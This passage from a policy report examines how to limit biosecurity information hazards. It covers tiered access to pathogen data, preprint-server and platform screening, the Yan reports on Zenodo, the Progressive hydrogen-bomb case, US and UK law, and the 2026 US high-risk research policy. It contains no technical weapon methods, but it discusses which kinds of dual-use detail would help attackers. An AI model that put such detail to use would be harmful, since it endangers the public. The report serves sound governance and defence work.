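Most data would stay open because sharing speeds up discovery and lets scientists check one another's work. Bloomfield and colleagues also want governments to be wary of limiting free expression. The rules would cover only newly created data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, co-author Jassi Pannu said that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post the riskiest data where anyone can download them anonymously. Axios also reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to the paper, they endorsed the general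 idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

The case for controlling data instead of models is mainly practical. Computing power and programming skill are becoming easier to get, but new data on pathogens still require expensive laboratory work by experts. Restricting the data could also make it safer to release model weights. For example, because the viral data were public, researchers could restore some of the ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out.

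The proposal assumes that a model learns dangerous skills mainly from data closely related to those skills, especially experiments that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn the same skills from the enormous quantity of sequences already online, restricting new experimental data would achieve much less, and the levels would need revision.

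RAND's procedure leaves decisions about restricting data to the institution that does the research, but Bloomfield and colleagues think self-regulation is probably inappropriate here. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear rules for every scientist, including those in private companies. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Other countries would need similar rules, because restricting a file in one country does little good if a laboratory elsewhere posts the same results.

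### When an outbreak begins

The strongest objection to restricting virus data is that scientists need them immediately during an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises their proposal but asks how this exception would have worked in January 2020.

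Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and companies were choosing vaccine designs. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Much of that early laboratory work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the disease was, and it might not have met by then.

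A government could avoid some of this delay by making openness the default in an emergency. For instance, credible reports of a new human disease could automatically suspend the restrictions for three months, and the panel would have to act to restore them. The risk is that a false alarm would make some dangerous data public, and nobody could withdraw them afterwards. That risk may be acceptable for data on a virus that is already spreading, since defenders need them urgently. It would be harder to justify for data from experiments that made the virus more dangerous.

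Databases with controlled access can still collect data quickly. GISAID, a virus database with rules on access and reuse, became a clearinghouse for genetic sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals and laboratories often upload sequences from a new outbreak within 24 to 48 hours, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. But critics complain that GISAID's governance is opaque and that it has blocked some users arbitrarily. The speed of uploads is encouraging for supporters of data levels, and the complaints support Bloomfield and colleagues' demand for a right of appeal.

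### Choosing an audience

Committees and access levels cover formal research, but most decisions about sensitive information are less formal, such as what to say at a conference or in an email to a colleague. In anonymous interviews with 80,000 Hours, biosecurity experts disagreed about how open to be, but several said they start by asking who needs to know.

The most cautious expert would disclose information publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need it. This expert compares biosecurity to the early 1940s, when even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Another expert adjusts the content to the audience, giving national security officials detailed facts, the wider biosecurity community a more general account of the risks, and the public perhaps nothing about misuse.

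An expert who works in government can take a worrying discovery directly to people able to change policy, but says that academics often cannot. The expert wants guidelines to help academics disclose such findings safely to someone who can act on them. The Paraphrase Project team knew whom to call, but a young scientist at a small university with a similar finding might not.

Some of the experts would share much more. One argues that vulnerabilities rarely fix themselves and governments will not spend money on a problem they have not heard about. After the horsepox experiment, this expert decided to publicise the risks of recreating viruses related to smallpox because policymakers were neglecting those risks. Another is usually unimpressed by colleagues' secrets but keeps them out of courtesy, and thinks excessive care now does more damage than carelessness.

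One interviewee recalls that a 2004 report from the US National Academies recommended making all genetic sequences of pathogens public, but thinks this is no longer right now that custom-made DNA is easier to get. The interviewee says it may be too late to protect what is already online, but scientists can still decide not to publicise the sequences of newly found viruses that might cause a pandemic.

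One expert admits having no disciplined method, and suspects that people disagree about dual-use research because they differ on how many attackers there are and how hard they would try. If almost nobody wants to cause a pandemic, most of the precautions are unnecessary. Neither the expert nor anyone else has good figures for this.

Journalists often face the same choice with a much larger audience. In April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation that reported on transcripts of chatbot conversations but withheld details from them. Withholding details lets a newspaper warn the public without printing the parts of an answer most useful to an attacker, but readers cannot judge whether the chatbot gave dangerous help or merely sounded convincing. An editor can reduce this problem by showing the full transcripts to several independent experts and reporting where they disagree. The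 attention hazard remains even when details are left out, because a very large audience still learns that someone asked a chatbot for this kind of help.

### What restricted access costs

Somebody has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, propose that research institutions vouch for staff who want to use biological AI tools, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. An institution knows its employees far better than a distant committee can, but the proposal would not help capable people who have no institution, such as the newsletter author.

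Even a good committee will turn away many honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 scientists apply for a restricted file and one of them is malicious. A committee with a 90 per cent chance of stopping the attacker, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing each honest applicant, will reject about 50 honest scientists. That would be worth it if the file could help cause a pandemic, but not if it would only save the attacker a week of library research.

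Delay is easier to measure. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, says approval may take up to 30 days. A month's delay is a nuisance in an ordinary project, but in early 2020 it would have taken up a large part of the time between the publication of the first coronavirus genome and the declaration of a pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to human genetic data to protect privacy, can take months to decide on a request. Scientists have complained that some of its decisions seem arbitrary, and Bloomfield and colleagues say appeals are difficult or impossible.

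Restricted access also makes replication harder, and scientists already had trouble replicating results. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) suggests that NIH may have pushed scientists to share data partly because prestigious journals had published fraudulent work that nobody could reproduce. Letting authors withhold data for safety could also protect those who are careless or dishonest. IBBIS's arrangement reduces this danger because approved critics can still examine the evidence, but fewer people will apply for access than would download a public file.

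Restricting access to their work also takes money and earns scientists little credit towards promotion. Few scientists who publish in *Science* can also endow a non-profit organisation to look after their data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who serves on promotion committees, says that it took years to persuade such committees to value openly shared software, and that most still would not regard a managed release as a meaningful contribution.

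### Whether withholding prevents misuse

No public evidence shows that any of these systems has stopped an attack. They are new, and the people they are meant to stop are probably very rare. Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer of custom DNA, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to James Diggans, its head of policy and biosecurity. Diggans, who co-wrote the Paraphrase Project paper, told WBHM that the number of people trying to misuse the technology "may be very close to zero". The low number of referrals is reassuring, although Twist can refer only the orders it notices. If attackers are that rare, IBBIS could run its programme perfectly for decades without encountering one.

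The RAND team offers some evidence that hostile groups read scientific journals. It cites reports that al-Qaeda's biological weapons effort relied entirely on published research and got as far as a rudimentary laboratory, but never produced the weapon it wanted. This makes it more plausible that withholding a method could hinder such groups. But al-Qaeda failed even with literature that was already public, so the case does not show whether removing the details from a few new papers would have slowed it down.

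Researchers could learn more without waiting for an attack. IBBIS could publish how many people apply, how long they wait and how many it refuses. RAND suggests that institutions consider releasing similar statistics about their own disclosure decisions. An access committee could test its checks directly by hiring people to apply under false identities. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting decoy data that legitimate projects are unlikely to need, so that anyone who opens it attracts attention. The data's owners would learn whether people were looking where they had no reason to look, but not what those people intended, since honest scientists might also open a decoy out of curiosity.

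## What platforms screen and what the law allows

Tiered access and data levels work only when an author agrees to use them. Anyone who doesn't want to wait for a committee can post the same material on a public website, often within minutes. Whether somebody stops them depends on how the website screens posts and, in a few cases, on the law.

### A survey of bioRxiv

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much dual-use research appears on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from American and international control lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens. They found matches in 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent.

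The AI model GPT-4.1 then scored the latest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned dual-use research, three pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five how much sensitive technical detail the abstract gave. The model scored each paper three times, and Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion.

If the latest 1,000 papers are representative of all 2,361, the same method would flag about 1 per cent of the whole collection:

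2,361 × 232 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 548 flagged papers

548 ÷ 52,713 ≈ 1.0 per cent

The estimate also assumes that the word filter rejected no paper that deserved a flag. Sharma and colleagues tested 500 of the rejected papers and found an average score of 0.02, compared with 1.16 for the papers the filter kept. The filter therefore seems to have missed little, though a sample with such a low average could still include one or two papers of real concern.

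A flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. One criterion covers any research on a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a vaccine study could be flagged. Only 114 of the 1,000 papers reached the threshold on a dual-use criterion, and 13 reached it in all three groups of criteria. Scaled up in the same way, those figures are about 0.5 per cent and 0.06 per cent of the collection.

The model read only titles and abstracts, but the details an attacker would need are usually in the methods section. It could therefore miss a dangerous paper with a dull abstract or flag a harmless one with an alarming abstract.

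The scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67 and none reached 0.80. Agreement was worst on two of the criteria for technical detail, which are probably the closest to practical danger. A second AI model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average, so the choice of model could greatly change how many papers are flagged. Human experts did not check the results on a large scale.

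The survey is useful as a rough estimate of how many papers a server would have to recheck. For this collection it comes to about five a week, which one part-time expert could probably handle. Sharma and colleagues do not argue that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were negligent. The server would have to keep the list of flagged papers private, because publishing it would create an attention hazard.

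### Rules on different platforms

Platforms differ most in whether anyone looks at a submission before the public can see it.

| Platform | Check before posting | Closest rule or practice on dangerous material |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | Staff, then a volunteer scientist; usually 24 to 48 hours | The volunteer considers whether posting could harm the public |
| medRxiv (medical preprints) | Screening; usually two to four days | Screeners look for dual-use research of concern |
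| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | Volunteer moderators | No mention of dual use, but arXiv may decline anything |
| Zenodo (research files of all kinds) | None in 2020 | Staff can remove a file but have left a widely rejected paper online |
| GitHub (software) | None | Allows research on software flaws, but may restrict code used in a current attack |
| Hugging Face (AI models and data) | None | Developers may choose to approve each person who downloads a file |
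| Substack (newsletters) | None | Bans incitement to violence |

Senior scientists volunteer to check papers for bioRxiv (2022). If one of them is worried about a paper, staff discuss it and can consult bioRxiv's founders or outside advisers. bioRxiv turns down about 5 per cent of submissions, counting all reasons. The clearest public harm it describes is from alarming or misleading claims, such as a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer. Volunteers with this example in mind may be better at spotting bad health advice than sound research with a dangerous use.

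medRxiv, bioRxiv's sister server, is more explicit about dual-use research. It accepts papers only in English because its staff cannot screen for dangerous content in other languages. Smith and Sandbrink recount that medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but made an exception for the COVID-19 virus because scientists needed to learn about new variants quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would build a similar exception into their data levels.

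Smith and Sandbrink compared the three preprint servers in 2022 and found no mention of security or safety in arXiv's account of its moderation. arXiv accepts work in quantitative biology, but its current rules still do not list dual-use research among the reasons for declining a paper. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had turned down over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

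Preprint servers may be stricter in practice than their written rules. Richard Sever, a founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, wrote that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent" and that the servers communicate regularly with arXiv. The forum post *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening* quotes him to support a proposal to offer the servers whatever they lack, such as money, software or people to vet papers.

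GitHub's rules came out of a dispute in March 2021, when the company, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email servers while criminals were attacking those servers. Other security researchers protested, and that June GitHub rewrote its policy to protect research that people could also misuse. It kept the power to restrict code that attackers are spreading through GitHub during an attack. This approach works tolerably well for software, but a platform that waited for a biological attack before restricting material would act far too late.

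Hugging Face lets developers require users to identify themselves or wait for approval before downloading a model. This is a basic form of managed access, and each developer decides whether to use it.

The newsletter author's article would probably fail bioRxiv's checks because it is a narrative review with no new data, which neither bioRxiv nor medRxiv accepts. Though unrelated to weapons, this rule also keeps articles that gather scattered literature off the servers that screen most carefully for danger. She can still post hers on Substack, which does not review posts before publication and where a sober history of a weapons programme would not count as incitement.

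### The Yan reports on Zenodo

In September 2020 Li-Meng Yan, a scientist who had left Hong Kong for the United States, uploaded a paper about the origin of the coronavirus to Zenodo, a site hosted by the European physics laboratory CERN. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cloaked Science* describes the paper as part of a political campaign backed by the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui.

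Anyone with an email address could upload a file to Zenodo, which published it immediately and automatically gave it a permanent identifier like those of journal papers. The identifier made the file easy to cite and may have made it look more authoritative. bioRxiv would have taken longer to post the paper, and someone would have read it first.

People viewed the paper 156,769 times and downloaded it 104,708 times on the first day. Other papers uploaded around the same time had only a few hundred views. The next day, Yan appeared on a television programme with an estimated 4.85 million viewers. By February 2021, the paper had passed a million views.

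Scientists at Johns Hopkins University published a rebuttal within a week, and experts elsewhere also rejected the paper's claims. One of the Johns Hopkins scientists said the team had thought for a long time about whether to respond, and did so because the paper was already getting more and more attention on social media.

Zenodo's staff considered removing the paper. They decided that removal would go against the spirit of the site and its terms of service, and that critics needed a stable copy to cite. But Zenodo had no discussion forum and no label for papers that experts had rejected, so readers who came directly to the paper would not see the criticism.

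Twitter suspended Yan's account two days after she opened it and hid one form of the link to the paper from searches, although shorter forms still worked. Facebook added warnings to posts of the television interview. By then the paper was on other websites, and a narrator had read it aloud on YouTube. Supporters presented the restrictions as censorship, which gave them another reason to tell people about the paper. Yan opened a second Twitter account and posted two more reports on Zenodo.

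The case mainly concerns misinformation, not an information hazard. Leaving a false paper online so that scientists can refute it is a reasonable policy, but that policy would make no sense for a working method of causing mass casualties. The Yan reports are still useful evidence of how quickly a paper can spread. Even if Zenodo had removed the first one after 24 hours, people would already have downloaded it more than 100,000 times.

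### Rising submissions and earlier oversight

Preprint servers are trying to screen a rapidly growing number of papers. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). In that last month, its staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 requests for help or other queries. Boboris, who works for arXiv, says AI tools are contributing to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier.

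In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers a month as a stopgap, but it still received about 42,000 papers that month (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Moderators also have to look for signs of careless AI use, such as invented references, which can get authors suspended for a year (CERN Courier, 2026).

A limit on papers per author reduces the workload but does little about information hazards, because an author needs only one paper to publish a dangerous method. The growth in submissions may make such a paper harder to notice. If moderators spent five extra minutes checking each of September's papers for security problems, it would take about 3,400 hours, or the monthly work of more than 20 full-time staff. A filter that sent only 1 per cent of papers to an expert would take far less time, but it would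 work only if it caught the dangerous papers.

In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink argued that preprints weaken any system that relies on journals to catch dangerous research, because authors can make their results public before an editor sees them. Authors also have little reason to prefer one preprint server to another, so they may choose one that posts without checks. The best time to review a project is therefore when scientists design it or apply for funding, because they can still change or abandon the experiment and there is no result to suppress.

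One opportunity to screen research is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before they begin. Scientists introduced it to stop people from changing their hypotheses after seeing the data, but the website that accepts the plan could also include questions about possible misuse. Smith and Sandbrink see more promise in registered reports, where a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the research starts and promises to publish the results if the team follows the plan. When sending the plan to reviewers, the editor could include a biosecurity expert, who could suggest a safer design or advise against the work.

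Preregistration would fit some projects badly because it suits research that tests a definite hypothesis, and worrying biology is more often exploratory, as Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge. The mousepox team, for example, was looking for a way to control mice, so it could hardly have registered a plan to defeat a vaccine. Publishing research plans, or a review that explained how someone might misuse the work, could also create new hazards.

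Smith and Sandbrink also suggest that the few large preprint servers could agree on a common policy. Authors would declare that their work had no dual-use potential, and if one server flagged a paper, the others would refuse to post it until it had passed suitable peer review. Funders and universities could require scientists to use only servers that took part. This would stop authors from trying one server after another, but a single mistaken flag could delay a sound paper on every participating server.

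*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a slightly later check, with universities and journals reviewing high-consequence manuscripts before formal submission. Publishers, funders and security agencies would decide in advance when to remove or delay methodological details. Sharma and colleagues suggest a simpler step, a checkbox for authors to declare sensitive content. It might alert honest authors to a risk of misuse they had not considered, but it would not stop anyone who lied.

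All these proposals depend on a funder, an employer or a journal that can impose conditions. The newsletter author has none of these, and nobody would review her project at an earlier stage.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

American law is strictest about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes the information it restricts, called restricted data, secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In principle, a citizen who works out a restricted fact from library books may not be free to publish it.

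The main test came in 1979, when the government sued the *Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The magazine argued, much as the newsletter author does, that Morland had only combined information that was already available. The government answered that the combination was new and that parts of it were restricted data.

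In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication of the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Such a country would fall in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Warren thought that wrongly allowing the article, which might contribute to a nuclear war, would be a much worse mistake than wrongly banning it, which would seriously harm free speech.

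The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the *Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can suppress restricted data that a private citizen has worked out independently, so that question is still unsettled.

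The case is a poor precedent for biology. Congress has never made information about biological weapons secret from birth, and it would be hard to write such a law without covering a lot of ordinary medicine. A judge who wanted to ban a biology article would not have the statute Warren relied on.

### Free speech and criminal intent

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it especially hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, although the documents were classified and the country was at war. Punishing someone afterwards is also difficult. Under a 1969 ruling, the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

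The law protects instructions less than advocacy when the author intends to help a criminal. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help murderers. Few publishers would concede this, and the case ended in a settlement, so it offers little guidance on how courts would treat a writer who had a legitimate purpose.

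A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, if the teacher intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it plans to do so. The law also covers distributing such information "by any means", including online, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

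This offence requires intent or knowledge, so an author who is merely careless does not commit it. The newsletter author wants to inform her subscribers about history. She has not committed the offence even if she badly misjudges the danger and a stranger later uses her article. It would be different if a subscriber told her he was planning an attack and she answered his technical questions.

British law goes further. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, it can be a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The courts have limited the offence to material that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes material such as railway timetables. A person with a reasonable excuse is not guilty, and since 2019 the law has expressly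 recognised journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses.

A second law, the Terrorism Act 2006, covers distributing publications that some readers would understand as meant mainly to help terrorists. An author can be guilty through recklessness, without intending to help anyone. A serious historical article would probably not be an offence, but an independent writer in Britain has more reason than an American one to worry about how a technical passage looks. Someone without a university post or a press card might also find it harder to show that she was doing research or journalism. The British approach lets the police act earlier against dangerous people, but it also creates more legal uncertainty for people who pose no threat.

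Neither country's speech law determines what a private company should host. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Substack or GitHub may remove an article that no American court would ban.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The newest American rules work by restricting research funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also prohibits federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad.

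Research that might fall under the gain-of-function definition needs a review by a new independent body before it can receive federal money. NIH said in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that such work would remain paused until NIH had set its own requirements, and that guidance was due within 120 days, by mid-November.

The policy covers scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funding, the institutions that receive it, and the agencies that provide it. A privately funded project at one of these institutions is partly covered. The institution must assess all its life-science research and report privately funded work of this kind each year. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The US Government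 acknowledges that stopping all such research, whoever pays for it, would require a new law.

The policy therefore does not cover an unfunded author who works alone, or the newsletter author, who does no experiments and asks for no grant. Purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, is also allowed unless it involves one of the countries, institutions or people of concern. The policy does apply if a funded team then proposes to make the designed agent.

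The US government's policy on high-risk life sciences research places few direct limits on publication. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for papers on possible gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review, but neither is compulsory. If a journal asks authors to identify such work in their cover letters, authors must describe their precautions and any conditions that came with the funding. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the government's health preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the policy is not intended to stop researchers from conducting or publishing basic or applied research.

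The indirect effects could be larger. A team that accepts a grant must follow its plan for reducing risk, which may include notifying a journal before submitting a paper or managing how the team shares information. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A recipient that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Scientists facing that penalty may leave more out of their papers than the policy requires, particularly while agencies are still explaining what it means.

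The policy also lists information hazards among the possible serious consequences officials should consider. A reviewer could therefore object to an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it. This moves the question of publication up to the funding stage, as Smith and Sandbrink recommended, but only for researchers who seek government funding.

### Remove, delay, refer or hide

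A platform that finds a worrying post can remove it, delay it, ask an expert, or make it harder to find. The best choice depends on how likely the platform is to be wrong and whether the public has already seen the post.

A platform that relies on software alone will block far more harmless papers than dangerous ones. Suppose that one preprint in 10,000 is dangerous enough to withhold, a figure invented for illustration. The collection that Sharma and colleagues searched would then contain about five such papers, but their method would flag about 548. Even if it caught all five, automatic removal would block more than 540 papers that should have appeared. Many would be about the diseases that most need vaccines, because those are the diseases on the control lists. Young scientists might respond by avoiding these subjects.

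Referring papers to experts takes much less work. If each of those 548 papers took an expert two hours, the work would come to about 11 hours a week over two years. The expert could read the methods section, which the software did not check, and ask the authors what they had left out. bioRxiv already has outside advisers, so it would mainly need to find people with experience of weapons as well as biology. It would be harder to resolve disagreements between experts, like those over the bird flu papers, because a preprint server that promises an answer in two days cannot hold a long debate.

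A delay is easiest to justify before posting. Most scientists can wait another week for a preprint to appear, since journals often take months. bioRxiv already tells some authors that their work should go through peer review first. During an outbreak a week may matter a great deal, so a server would need a quick route for urgent findings. A delay only postpones the hazard unless someone uses the time to consult an expert or warn the people who can fix the problem.

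Removing a paper is less effective once it is public, because search engines, archives and readers may have copies. arXiv and medRxiv also treat posted papers as part of the permanent scientific record. When an author withdraws a paper from medRxiv, the server adds a notice but leaves the original available, which is sensible for a paper with a mistake but does not keep a dangerous method from readers. medRxiv says it has removed papers entirely for legal or safety reasons in extremely rare cases.

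Removal can still help if few people have noticed the post. A technical article with 40 readers may have no copies elsewhere, and taking it down quietly could keep it from the next 4,000. Removing an article that is already famous would achieve little and might bring it new readers, as happened when supporters of the Yan reports complained of censorship. Similarly, the lawsuit against the *Progressive* made a small magazine's article national news and encouraged other amateurs to work out the secret.

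Reducing a post's visibility attracts less notice than removing it. A platform can leave an article online but stop recommending it or keep it out of search results. Zenodo's volunteers did something like this when they left Yan's second report out of the site's COVID-19 collection. The second report had about 230,000 views by February 2021, compared with more than a million for the first, but interest may have faded anyway. Lower visibility works best against readers who would have come across the idea by chance, and does little to stop someone who already knows what to look for. With weapon-relevant knowledge, one such reader may be enough to cause harm.

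Secret restrictions also create fairness problems. An author who does not know a platform has hidden her article cannot appeal, and outsiders cannot see whether the platform treats unpopular opinions as security risks. A full public explanation would point readers to the dangerous passage, so a platform could instead tell the author privately, let a second expert review the appeal, and publish only the number of posts it restricts each year.

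The easiest precaution for a newsletter may come from a reader. The subscriber who objected to the article could have written to the author privately, named the paragraph that worried him and suggested a vaguer version. She might have refused, but most authors in her position do not want to help a murderer. A private message also would not have drawn other subscribers' attention to the paragraph.
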